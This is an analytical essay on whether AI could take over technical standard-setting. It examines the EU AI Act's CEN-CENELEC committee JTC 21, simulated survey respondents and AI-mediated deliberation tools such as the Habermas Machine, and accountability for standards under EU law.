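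Whether a rule can be changed in practice depends on who has the power to change it and how hard a change would be for them. Congress abandoned its first approach to toxic pollutants after 20 years, and Japan's ministry can revise a target once its year has passed. Bitcoin's users can change their software at any time, but only if enough of them do it together. A standards committee could keep the right to switch a model off, subject to the law on delegation. To use that right, the committee would need a fallback limit ready and manufacturers who could return to it without rebuilding their products.

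## How well the consensus bodies represent people and meet deadlines

Even an AI model with tight limits needs people to set its goal and switch it off. For technical standards, those people would mostly be members of the existing committees, which full delegation would replace. Supporters of delegation say these committees are slow and that industry captures them easily.

The EU's AI Act provides the best recent test of that charge. The Act, which became law in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. The test is unusually hard because a system built to write standards for ordinary products had to produce standards on bias and fundamental rights. A committee that struggles with these subjects may still do well with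 ordinary products.

### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, tried to compile one. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21. They added people whom others had described as members, and a few from sources such as conference profiles. They found 143 people:

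| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure, 55%, combines companies and consultancies. The group is open about its method and concedes that its list is incomplete. The Commission told it that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, the true share could be from 39% to 68%, depending on how many of the missing 57 worked for companies or consultancies. The group sees no reason to assume a bias in who mentions the committee online, but this is debatable because consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their expertise.

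In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged to the campaigners that most participants came from industry. But in February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. It based the later claim on a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025, and did not state how many people had answered.

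The two counts may be closer than they look. Companies alone make up only 38% of the names on the campaigners' list. Classing consultants as independents puts 62% of the committee outside industry, while classing them with their likely clients gives industry a majority. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whom they represent, so outsiders cannot tell which classification is more accurate. The Commission can't look it up either, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

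### Votes, money and time

EU law gives small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers a right to representation through four organisations: SBS, ANEC, ECOS and the trade union confederation ETUC. These organisations can argue in the working groups, but only national delegations vote on the drafts. Each delegation follows the position its national "mirror committee" has agreed. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch mirror committees. Two of the 89 British members came from civil society.

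A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, until it became clear that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that experts from different countries had defended comments from their shared employer. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three delegations. Heads of delegation must present the position agreed at home, which limits Microsoft's power, but they are still well placed to steer a discussion.

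*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, argues that economic power alone doesn't decide who wins at ISO and the IEC. Each country is represented there by one national body, so the firms that do best are those that hear of a proposal early and whose national body can quickly combine their views into a single position. European countries fit this structure well because they typically have one recognised body at the top. The United States has many competing standards organisations and fits it badly, so American firms have had less influence than the size of their market would suggest.

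JTC 21 complicates this theory because American multinationals can use their European branches to enter through the same national bodies that gave European firms their advantage. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives on the campaigners' list, about 13 people, worked for American corporations. All of civil society had the same number. These companies have ample staff time and experience. An officer on one national committee estimated that about 20 people really followed the work and that at most five wrote the standards.

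Experts usually pay for their own travel, and one non-profit waited nine months for access to documents. EU grants offset some of the disadvantage. They average €1.65 million a year for SBS, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. The total, about €4.2 million a year, covers their work on every subject, from AI to household appliances. The funding gives some of these groups real influence. SBS leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS, whose funding is for the environment as a whole, mostly observes the AI work.

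According to Büthe and Mattli, poorer countries do worse because a national body with few staff learns of proposals late and has few experts to send. At ISO their votes count as much as Germany's, but the countries that nominate experts shape the draft long before the ballot. Most poorer countries have no say in European standards. A software company in Kenya that wants to sell in the EU may need to follow JTC 21's standards, but Kenya has no vote on them. Even countries with a vote don't all attend. CEN-CENELEC has 34 national members, but participants in JTC 21's November 2025 meeting came from 22 European countries.

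### A dispute over the word "risk"

The committee's make-up matters because different groups of experts write different texts. ISO and the IEC had already published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, whose editor worked for Microsoft. According to an expert who sat on both committees, American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use it for the AI Act. But the Commission found that the standard defined risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO definition, a company could have weighed protections for the public against its own opportunities and profit.

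The same expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody had challenged the definition at the international level. JTC 21, where more public-interest groups were present and the Commission was observing, challenged it and decided to write its own standard on quality management. The dispute delayed the start of that work by more than a year.

This episode is evidence both for and against the consensus bodies. An industry-heavy committee approved a definition that suited industry, and a more mixed committee caught the problem, but doing so caused a long delay. The episode also weakens the case for using AI instead. A model trained on published AI standards would probably have started from the ISO definition, because that was the one in print.

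### Two missed deadlines

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, which gave the committee 23 months. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) puts the average time to set a standard at six years. The Act was also unfinished when the work began. CEN and CENELEC missed the April date, and in June the Commission moved it to August 2025. They had already told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026, and they missed the August date too.

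People close to the process explain the delay in different ways. At the November 2025 meeting, Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise. A presentation filed with the Council of the EU that year mentioned the time that consensus takes and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. The working group on risk management alone was going through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large technology companies of stalling because they would rather have the rules made at ISO. That suspicion is unconfirmed, and the other explanations seem sufficient.

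### What the shortcut removed

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure to speed up the development of standards, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then see for information and final comments. If the national bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual second ballot, called the Formal Vote.

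ISO also skips its last ballot when a draft needs no technical changes, but CEN and CENELEC went further. Once a draft had passed the enquiry, they would leave any comments on it to the next edition, and work on that edition would start immediately after the current one was published. Even if an objection correctly identified an important error, the standard would therefore be published with the error in it.

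This affects some participants more than others. A national body that dislikes a draft can vote against it at the enquiry. ANEC and ETUC have no vote, so their influence depends on persuading the working groups and having their comments answered, and the shortcut weakened both. Members of the public can comment on drafts through online platforms run by 31 national bodies (CEN, 2025), but their comments have much less effect if nobody has to deal with them before publication.

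Leaders of several of the standards projects objected within days. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that they asked for the consensus process back and argued that giving drafts to handpicked experts broke the bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's summary of the dispute, records that CEN and CENELEC relied on existing rules and called the measures targeted and temporary. The Commission supported them. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the committee's chair drew up a plan to take the experts' concerns into account.

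The objectors had the better argument on consensus, at least as ISO and the IEC define it, because putting off answers to objections until after publication is not an attempt to reconcile them. The boards could reply that late standards also harm people, and that a flawed first edition with a quick correction may be better than nothing. Supporters of AI make the same argument for rapid updating, and here the leaders of a consensus body made it too.

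### The long route arrives first

Legislators also postponed the deadline for companies. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems until standards and other support were available, and the EU adopted a version of this in 2026 in the Digital Omnibus on AI. Duties due in August 2026 will now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the duties start in August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only given itself more time.

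One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed the process. It grew out of the quarrel over risk, and its working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the boards began the meeting that produced the shortcut. The public enquiry ran until January, and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the standard, records a formal approval vote that closed in June. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's legal effect from 14 October 2026, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

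All the other standards that the Commission had requested were still in development in late October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that is kept up to date. CEN and CENELEC had adopted the shortcut to have the key standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. So the only finished standard was one whose drafters had already agreed and that still went to a final ballot. This single case can't show that the shortcut failed, because the six drafts given to the small group were already the most delayed. But it does suggest that disagreement delayed the standards more than the number of formal stages did.

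EN 18286 took 41 months from the Commission's request to legal effect, well under the six-year average, so JTC 21 has not been especially slow by the usual measure. But the law required the standards much sooner than the system normally produces them. JTC 21 can also finish documents when less depends on them. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published documents from the committee, including a report on environmentally sustainable AI.

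### Companies fill the gap

While the standards are missing, somebody still has to decide what the law's general words require. Cofone argued in June 2026, in Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, that the companies being regulated end up doing it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A law requires AI systems to be, for example, accurate and open to human oversight, without defining how accurate or what kind of oversight.
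2. The bodies that should supply the definitions have not done so.
3. Each provider therefore works out its own definition and documents how its system meets it.
4. When something goes wrong, courts and regulators have little else to look at, so the provider's documents begin to determine what the law means.

Suppose a public agency buys a system that flags possible benefit fraud. No standard sets an acceptable rate of false accusations, so the agency or its supplier picks one. If the system wrongly flags a family, a court may then judge the system by a rate that its own supplier chose.

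Cofone illustrates the danger with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. With no outside benchmark for errors or human review, nothing forced a correction before the harm built up. The case supports the claim that benchmarks matter, but it is weaker evidence that private companies write the rules, since the authority was a public body. Hiring in the United States is a better example of that. Federal guidelines from 1978 explain how to test whether a hiring method discriminates, but they were written for paper-and-pencil tests. Nobody has written an equivalent for AI hiring tools, so the companies that run them decide for themselves how to test for discrimination.

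The last step of the argument is a prediction, and Cofone acknowledges that judges may reject what providers have written. The postponement gives the standards bodies until the end of 2027 to catch up before most high-risk duties apply. But companies are designing their systems now, and if a standard is finished after those systems are built, the standards bodies will be under strong pressure to accept what the companies have done.

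An AI system should therefore be compared with what happens when a committee fails to agree. The result may well be a private rule that no outsider has commented on, and consumer groups have even less influence over that than over JTC 21. A provider could also ask its own model to write the missing definitions, which would come close to full delegation without any public body having chosen it.

### Repairs that don't need AI

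The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes one group of researchers' proposal for a "twin track" system. The European standards organisations would keep the work they do well, such as compatibility and basic product safety, while the Commission would preside over the drafting of standards for the EU's digital laws. This would give the value choices to a public institution that answers to elected politicians.

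The AI Act already gives the Commission a version of this power by allowing it to issue "common specifications" where standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. It may also lack the staff. It assigned about a dozen officials to review all the drafts in February 2025, while the committee had more than 200 experts.

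It would be simpler to spend more on participation. Doubling the grants to all four organisations would cost another €4.2 million a year, a trivial sum for the EU. But they would still have no votes and no automatic access to the ISO and IEC committees where much of the text originates. A right to a written answer before publication might help them more than funding for another salary, and the October shortcut removed that kind of protection.

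Publishing who works for whom would be even easier. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would shut out the companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the expertise. That is a fair objection to excluding people with a conflict, but it doesn't justify keeping their employers secret. The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. Its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the standards are meaningfully reviewed before approval, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

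The largest reform, which the Commission proposed on 6 October 2026, would change the EU's rules on standardisation to cut the average time from six years to four. That is still more than twice what the Commission allowed for the AI Act. The proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission may use common specifications and let other standards organisations contribute. It is also meant to widen participation for smaller firms. Speed and wider participation may conflict, because outside organisations could produce specifications quickly, but an industry consortium that writes them need not include anyone like ANEC.

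### Better committees or no committees

AI could help most with the shortage of expertise, for example by finding contradictions between drafts, and that requires no change in who decides.

AI would have more trouble fixing unequal influence, because whoever builds and instructs the system would inherit the influence that companies now have to share. The AI Act's standards are where committees have struggled most visibly, but they would be an especially bad place to start using AI. Several companies with people on JTC 21 also develop large AI models, so a model that wrote these standards might come from a firm that has to comply with them, a conflict that would not arise with a standard for toasters.

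Replacing JTC 21 with an AI system would have saved the year the committee spent arguing about risk, but the AI system would then have decided whether companies may trade off other people's rights against their own profit.

AI compares more favourably with private default. Cofone tests a rule by whether a regulator can use it to judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. The Commission could have an AI system draft a common specification, open the draft to comment and then issue it. That specification could pass Cofone's test, and it might be ready years before a consensus standard. Officials able to find its faults would need to ratify it, and a dozen of them would probably not be enough.

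## Whether AI can speak for affected parties

Many people affected by a standard have no representative on the committee that writes it, and an AI system might seem able to speak for them. In the toaster dispute, speaking for parents could mean three things. A system could predict what parents would say about a limit of 45 kelvin above room temperature. It could find wording that both parents and manufacturers accept. Or it could act with the parents' authority, so that its agreement or refusal counts as theirs.

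Researchers can test an AI system's prediction of parents' views by asking real parents, and a text it proposes by letting the group vote on it. Even perfect predictions don't give the system authority to speak for parents, which depends on whether they appointed it and can dismiss it.

### Simulated respondents

Companies now sell surveys, known as silicon samples, in which a language model receives a description of a person and answers in that person's place. If the model also receives the person's answers to earlier surveys, researchers call the result a digital twin.

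Extra detail about each person helps surprisingly little. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built AI twins of Americans who had each answered over 500 questions, then put new questions to both the twins and the people. The 19 studies covered 164 outcomes and 1,784 participants. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, models given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins' answers reflected differences between people somewhat better than the demographic models' did, but correlated only weakly with the real answers, at 0.20 on average. The twins' average answer missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking ten people.

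A committee would usually need to know how groups such as parents or people with poor eyesight differ from everyone else, rather than the average. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) tested 14 models on a survey of 1,000 Americans about economic inequality, and 11 of them on a second survey of 1,513 about national identity. Each model received eight of a person's other answers and 15 demographic facts. In the first survey, 1,281 pairs of groups clearly differed by at least five percentage points. The typical open-weight model reproduced 42% of those differences, and the best models, including commercial ones, reproduced about 60%.

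About one in nine of the differences that the models did show were in the wrong direction. The share was fewer than one in ten for differences between income groups, about a quarter for religious groups, and almost half for ethnic groups in the second survey. For example, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the 11 open-weight models had atheists saying it more often.

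The models reproduced 76% of the differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but 22% of the differences in their attitudes. A standards committee needs more help with attitudes, because it can look up how many households have small children but not how much more those households would pay for a cooler toaster.

Wang, Shan and Ku also gave the models one person's answers with another person's demographic profile, and the models' responses mostly followed the profile. Real respondents with high incomes were 45 points more likely than those with modest incomes to own shares or similar investments. The simulated gap was 51 points when the researchers grouped the models' responses by the income in the borrowed profile, but only two points when they grouped them by the respondents' real income.

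Other tests also show larger errors for some groups. Smith's report for the Pew Research Center, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), concludes that digital twins estimate public opinion poorly and are especially unreliable for Republicans and Black adults. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports errors of 10 to 14 points for each party group, compared with 6.6 overall. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in that result. It also found that raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 barely changed the error, as one would expect if the model, rather than the sample size, were the cause.

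Wang, Shan and Ku found that models make groups look too similar, but Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that they exaggerate the differences between groups. The methods may explain this disagreement. Pew took one answer from each twin, while Wang, Shan and Ku used the probability that the model gave to every possible answer. If a model rates an answer 70% likely for each member of a group and gives that answer every time, the survey will show the whole group agreeing. A committee that bought such a survey could therefore get either distortion, depending on a technical setting it might never be told about.

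Plausible averages can hide differences between simulated respondents and the people they represent. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) matched simulated respondents to 2,012 real ones from the World Values Survey. The averages were moderately close, but a simulated person's answer pattern overlapped with the matching real person's only about 40% of the time.

### Why models sound like outsiders

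The training data help explain these errors. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, point out that online text rarely states who wrote it. A sighted person may well have written a text that mentions blind people, so a model that answers "as a blind person" may be repeating what others suppose. Wang and colleagues call this misportrayal. A second fault, flattening, arises because training rewards the most likely answer, which removes the variety within a group.

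One study recruited 3,200 people across 16 identities and compared their answers with those of four models from 2023. Some participants wrote as members of their own group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. On questions about daily life and politics, the models' portrayals of non-binary people and people with impaired vision were usually closer to the imitations than to group members' own answers. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 described views "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me". The models showed no such bias when judging whether a message was offensive. Giving the model a typical name instead of a group label reduced the problem but did not remove it.

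The models are old, but the later studies found related faults in newer ones. If a committee asked a model whether a guard would make a toaster awkward for someone with stiff fingers, the model could easily miss the complaint that all such people would make and produce an articulate one that is not theirs.

Small children cannot fill in a questionnaire, so nobody can check a simulated two-year-old's answers against real ones. The committee needs to know what would injure these children, and hospital records are better evidence of that than any simulated opinion.

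### The Habermas Machine

Finding a text that people accept is easier to test, and the results are better. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system at Google DeepMind that they called the Habermas Machine. Its namesake, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works like this:

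1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election in which every vote counts equally, and shows the group the leading drafts.
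5. The participants rank those drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system drafts revised statements that take account of the criticisms. The group ranks them, and each person then chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

This method also uses prediction, but only to select drafts. The participants see the text and vote on it, so they can reject a statement that misrepresents their views, which people simulated in a silicon sample cannot do.

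The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one of them, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators were trained participants who could earn a bonus, not professionals. Independent raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority.

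Discussion through the machine also brought people closer together. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. In divided groups, the minority averaged 29% of members, and its views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. Tessler and colleagues found similar agreement in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to match the UK population.

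Even so, about six in ten groups were still divided at the end, so a winning statement is not consensus as ISO defines it. The questions were political, and the groups had at most five members. The system also did not check facts, so if everyone in a group believed 80 °C metal was safe to touch, the statement could repeat the mistake.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with free discussion, and that Habermas never meant consensus to be the target. The objection has less force for a standards committee, which eventually needs an agreed text. But rewarding a system for agreement could encourage vague wording, which would make a requirement such as a temperature limit useless.

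### Larger groups and later uses

Standards can affect millions of people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggests dividing 1,000 people among 100 tables of ten. An AI mediator would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among those groups. People could inspect the statements at every level, an advantage over a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

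However, it could be hard on small groups. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 have a toddler at home and the organisers seat everyone at random. About 60 tables would have no such parent, and about 31 would have exactly one. A concern the whole meeting should consider could disappear at the first level because, at most tables, no more than one person would share it. Seating the parents together would help, but the organisers would have to know beforehand whose concern mattered.

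Other teams have built similar tools. *From Divergence to Consensus* (Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles, 2025) reports an experiment in which a language model proposed a text, asked participants who rejected it why, and then tried again. The researchers measured success by how closely the final wording resembled participants' original views. That is a poor measure for standards, because a text can resemble an objection without answering it. The paper also describes earlier field uses of D-agree, a discussion platform with an AI facilitator, in Japan and several Afghan cities.

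### A guarantee of proportional representation

The Habermas Machine produces one final statement. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz, Parkes and colleagues, 2023) instead produces a short list of statements meant to reflect the range of opinion, much as a proportionally elected parliament does.

If 100 people take part and the slate has five statements, each statement must represent 20 people. The guarantee is that no group of 20 or more can name another statement that all of them would rate at least, say, six out of seven while each of them rates their assigned statement below six. The same must hold at every other rating. The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, not just those that somebody submitted.

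Nobody could list all possible statements, so a language model predicts how much each participant would agree with any given statement and writes the one that best suits a group of participants. The method looks for the statement that 20 people would support most strongly, adds it to the slate, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search with the rest. According to *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), the original team used this approach to produce five statements that represent American opinion on how far chatbots should adapt to their users.

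The mathematical guarantee assumes that the model does both jobs correctly. If the model wrongly predicts a religious minority's views, it may count members of that minority as satisfied with a statement they would reject. The proof would still be valid, but it would apply only to the views the model predicted.

Even a perfect model would leave two difficulties for standards. First, the guarantee depends on numbers, so ten parents among 100 participants are too few to claim one of five statements, however badly their children may be burned. Relying on numbers is also risky when AI can produce comments in bulk. Second, a product standard usually needs only one limit. With a slate of one, the guarantee offers almost no protection, because it can fail only if all 100 participants would prefer some other text.

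The method suits the start of a project better. A committee could use it to turn thousands of comments into a list of the main concerns, then add any serious harms that too few people had mentioned to make the list.

### Three objectors out of 20

A popular text can still be unfair to the people it affects most. Suppose 20 people discuss two proposals for a toaster's metal surface. Proposal A keeps the limit at 45 kelvin above room temperature and adds a safety campaign. Proposal B lowers it to 38 kelvin after three years. Three of the 20 have small children, who would suffer nearly all the burns. Everyone rates both proposals from 1 to 7:

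| Participants | Number | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, retailers and other buyers | 17 | 6 | 5 |
| Parents of small children | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Average of all 20 | | 5.25 | 5.15 |

Proposal A wins the vote by 17 to three and has the higher average rating. The Habermas Machine would choose it, since a ranked election between two options is a majority vote. The parents could criticise the text, and a revised version might promise clearer warnings. Weighting their view by their numbers would not help much either. They are 15% of the group, so the figure would move 15% of the way from 45 to 38, to about 44.

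A different voting rule would reverse the result. If the system chose the text with the highest minimum rating, Proposal B would win, because its lowest rating is 5 and Proposal A's is 1. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues explain that a predecessor of the Habermas Machine could use such a rule. They also warn that systems based on the strength of people's preferences may reward exaggeration. For example, a manufacturer could block 38 kelvin by rating it 1. Whoever chooses the voting rule can therefore settle the dispute before the discussion starts.

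ISO's definition of consensus focuses on the objection rather than the total. Burns are clearly a substantial issue, and people whose children bear nearly all the harm have a strong claim to count as an important part of the interests concerned, even if they are only three out of 20. The chair should not declare consensus on Proposal A until the committee has seriously tried to meet their objection, especially since the majority likes Proposal B nearly as much.

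Under this rule, the committee would have to answer the parents' reasons, but the parents wouldn't have a veto. If the draft went to a ballot of 20 countries, three negative votes would be too few to block it.

An AI mediator could follow a similar rule and stop whenever the people objecting bear a serious harm, but those people would have to be real. An objection is sustained only if somebody hears the committee's answer and decides that it isn't good enough. A simulated parent can produce another objection or drop the first one on request, but the chair can't learn from either response whether any real parent would accept the limit.

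### Acting with someone's authority

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website that comes closest to giving AI systems this kind of authority. Each user's agent interviews them, stores what it learns and joins discussions on their behalf. It writes opinions, proposes group statements and ranks other agents' statements. Users choose to have an agent, and they can correct or withdraw anything it has written. In principle, that meets both conditions, appointment and dismissal.

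In practice, users hardly supervised their agents. Of 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but there are signs that the opinions needed checking. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, although nearly all those agents had substantial notes about their users. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

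The site's design makes this neglect easy. An agent can join discussions its user never hears about, and a weekly email highlights only one of its actions. Correcting the agent's notes does not change the opinions it has already submitted. Users have more to check when their agents do more, so those with the busiest agents may have the least control.

Jarrett and others, cited by Low and colleagues, use a different standard for representation, under which an agent represents a person if the group reaches the same result as it would have with the person present. This is still a test of prediction. An agent could pass it without the person's knowledge, and the person would have no obvious reason to feel bound by what the agent agreed to.

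An existing organisation such as ANEC could solve part of this problem by instructing an AI agent, reading what it submits to a working group and switching it off if it departs from its instructions. The agent would act under ANEC's authority and help a small staff cover more meetings, although ISO and the IEC do not currently let anyone use AI as a substitute for attending. The young children ANEC represents did not appoint it, but EU law gives it a mandate. An agent that the standards body itself set up to represent consumers would have no such mandate, because the body would be appointing its own critic and could dismiss it for raising inconvenient objections.

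### The empty chair

Supporters of simulation can reply that these criticisms compare AI with an ideal. If nobody on the committee has stiff fingers, even a crude imitation of someone who does might notice something that 20 healthy engineers had missed. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) offers some support from emergency planning. One planner complained that ordinary exercises involve "a kind of blank human", with everyone implicitly assumed to behave the same way. The study concludes that simulations can become useful for such work under specific design conditions.

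The argument is sound but incomplete, because a simulated participant can also make it harder to notice that the real party is absent. An empty seat can at least prompt people to ask who is missing. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) warn in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that even a simulation everyone knows is imperfect can gain authority once it enters the official record, and that later decision-makers may treat it as established fact. For example, a committee's minutes might note that simulated consumers had no objection to a limit, and five years later somebody might cite this as evidence that real consumers agreed.

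Luo and colleagues oppose simulating a population without its participation. Members should help choose what the simulation covers, check it against their own experience and have a formal chance to contest its results. Even an accurate simulation can be misused. A simulation of parents could help a committee protect children, but it could also help a manufacturer find out how hot a toaster can get before parents complain.

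Committees can also usually consult affected people instead of simulating them. If digital twins estimate an average about as well as ten real people do, a committee with three years to write a standard could ask ten people. They would be too few to measure public opinion, but they could explain their answers, and one might mention a problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

Simulated objections deserve more attention than simulated consent. If a model simulating someone with arthritis generates a complaint that a guard is hard to lift, the committee can ask people with arthritis whether that's true, and a false alarm takes only a few phone calls to rule out. The committee learns almost nothing from the absence of a complaint, because models miss so many of the real differences between groups. Treating that absence as approval could leave people with a product they cannot use.

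Simulating an absent party is better than ignoring it when the simulation prompts the committee to consult real people. For instance, a simulation might indicate that a software company in Kenya would struggle to find a laboratory for a required test. The committee could then ask Kenya's national standards body before fixing the requirement. But the committee shouldn't count the simulation as participation, treat it as evidence of consensus or use it to justify spending less on groups like ANEC.

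The hardest cases are those in which nobody can consult the people affected, because the matter is urgent or they haven't been born. A simulation of their views may then be useful, if the committee treats it as an informed guess. In an emergency, the committee could also make the clause expire after a year unless real users have commented on it by then.

Better models would reduce many of the errors, but standard-setters would still need to ask the people affected. The Pew Research Center accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but holds that the point of polling is to ask real people. Asking them matters even more for a standard than for a poll, because a parent on a committee can change her mind after seeing the burn data, offer to accept 40 kelvin in return for an earlier date, or refuse.

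## Who controls and answers for a standard that no person decided

However carefully a committee consults people beforehand, some of its standards will be wrong, and someone then has to answer for them. Under a widely used definition of accountability that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave in 2007, one party must explain and justify what it did, a forum can question it and pass judgement, and the party may face consequences. Standards bodies usually also let someone who loses an argument appeal to other people. A body can easily have one of these parts without the rest, as when a committee explains itself by publishing careful reasons but ignores every complaint.

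### The same mistake by a committee and by a machine

A plain factual error is the easiest case to follow because nobody will defend it. A standard for a metal grip that people hold for about a minute might mistakenly use CENELEC's burn threshold for wood, 60 °C, instead of the 51 °C for bare metal. A grip at 58 °C would then comply with the standard but burn people's hands.

If a committee made the mistake, there is usually somebody to ask. The secretary has the drafts and the replies to comments, and the expert who prepared the table can say where the figure came from. National bodies can question the committee and appeal to ISO's governing boards. If the standard is harmonised, an EU member state can also file an objection with the European Commission, which can withdraw the presumption of conformity. The person with the burned hand has none of these rights, but she can sue the manufacturer,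 which will cite the standard in its defence.

An AI system would not have to do much to match committees' record on accountability. When a figure in a standard is wrong, the committee corrects it and the expert behind it may lose some standing, but committee members hardly ever face penalties. Correction can also be very slow. On the toaster standard, the Commission acted in 2017 on a problem that people had complained about in 1999.

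If an AI system had set the figure without human approval, people could easily get an explanation from it but would find that explanation hard to trust. The system might identify the error as soon as someone asked about the grip, or it might produce a fluent defence of 60 °C. Either answer would be new text that might not describe how the system arrived at the figure. The people involved might not know how it did so either. The standards body could blame the company that built the model, and the company could blame the body's instructions, which a contractor may have written.

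An appeal would be worthless if it only meant running the same model again. Engineers can retrain or replace the model, which may prevent it from repeating an error more reliably than embarrassing an expert would. But this has little effect on the people in charge, and the fear of personal consequences is part of why people check a table before they publish it.

### What European law would allow

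In James Elliott (2016), a builder sued the supplier of the stone fill under a Dublin youth centre after pyrite in the stone cracked the floors and ceilings. The dispute involved a harmonised standard for such stone, which a private body had written. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could interpret a privately written standard, and the Court decided that it could because the standard formed part of EU law. The Court can therefore settle disputes over what a harmonised standard means.

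The Court relied on the standard's legal effects and on the Commission's supervision of the process, so its ruling would probably also apply to a text written by an AI system once the Commission had published the text's reference. This is an inference, because the case concerned a standard written by people. Reaching publication would be harder, because the EU's regulation on standardisation requires the European bodies to encourage and facilitate participation by consumers and other interested parties, which is difficult to reconcile with full delegation to an AI system.

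Meroni (1958) sets a further limit. The executive of the European Coal and Steel Community had let private-law bodies run a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can review against objective criteria, but not wide discretion that amounts to making policy.

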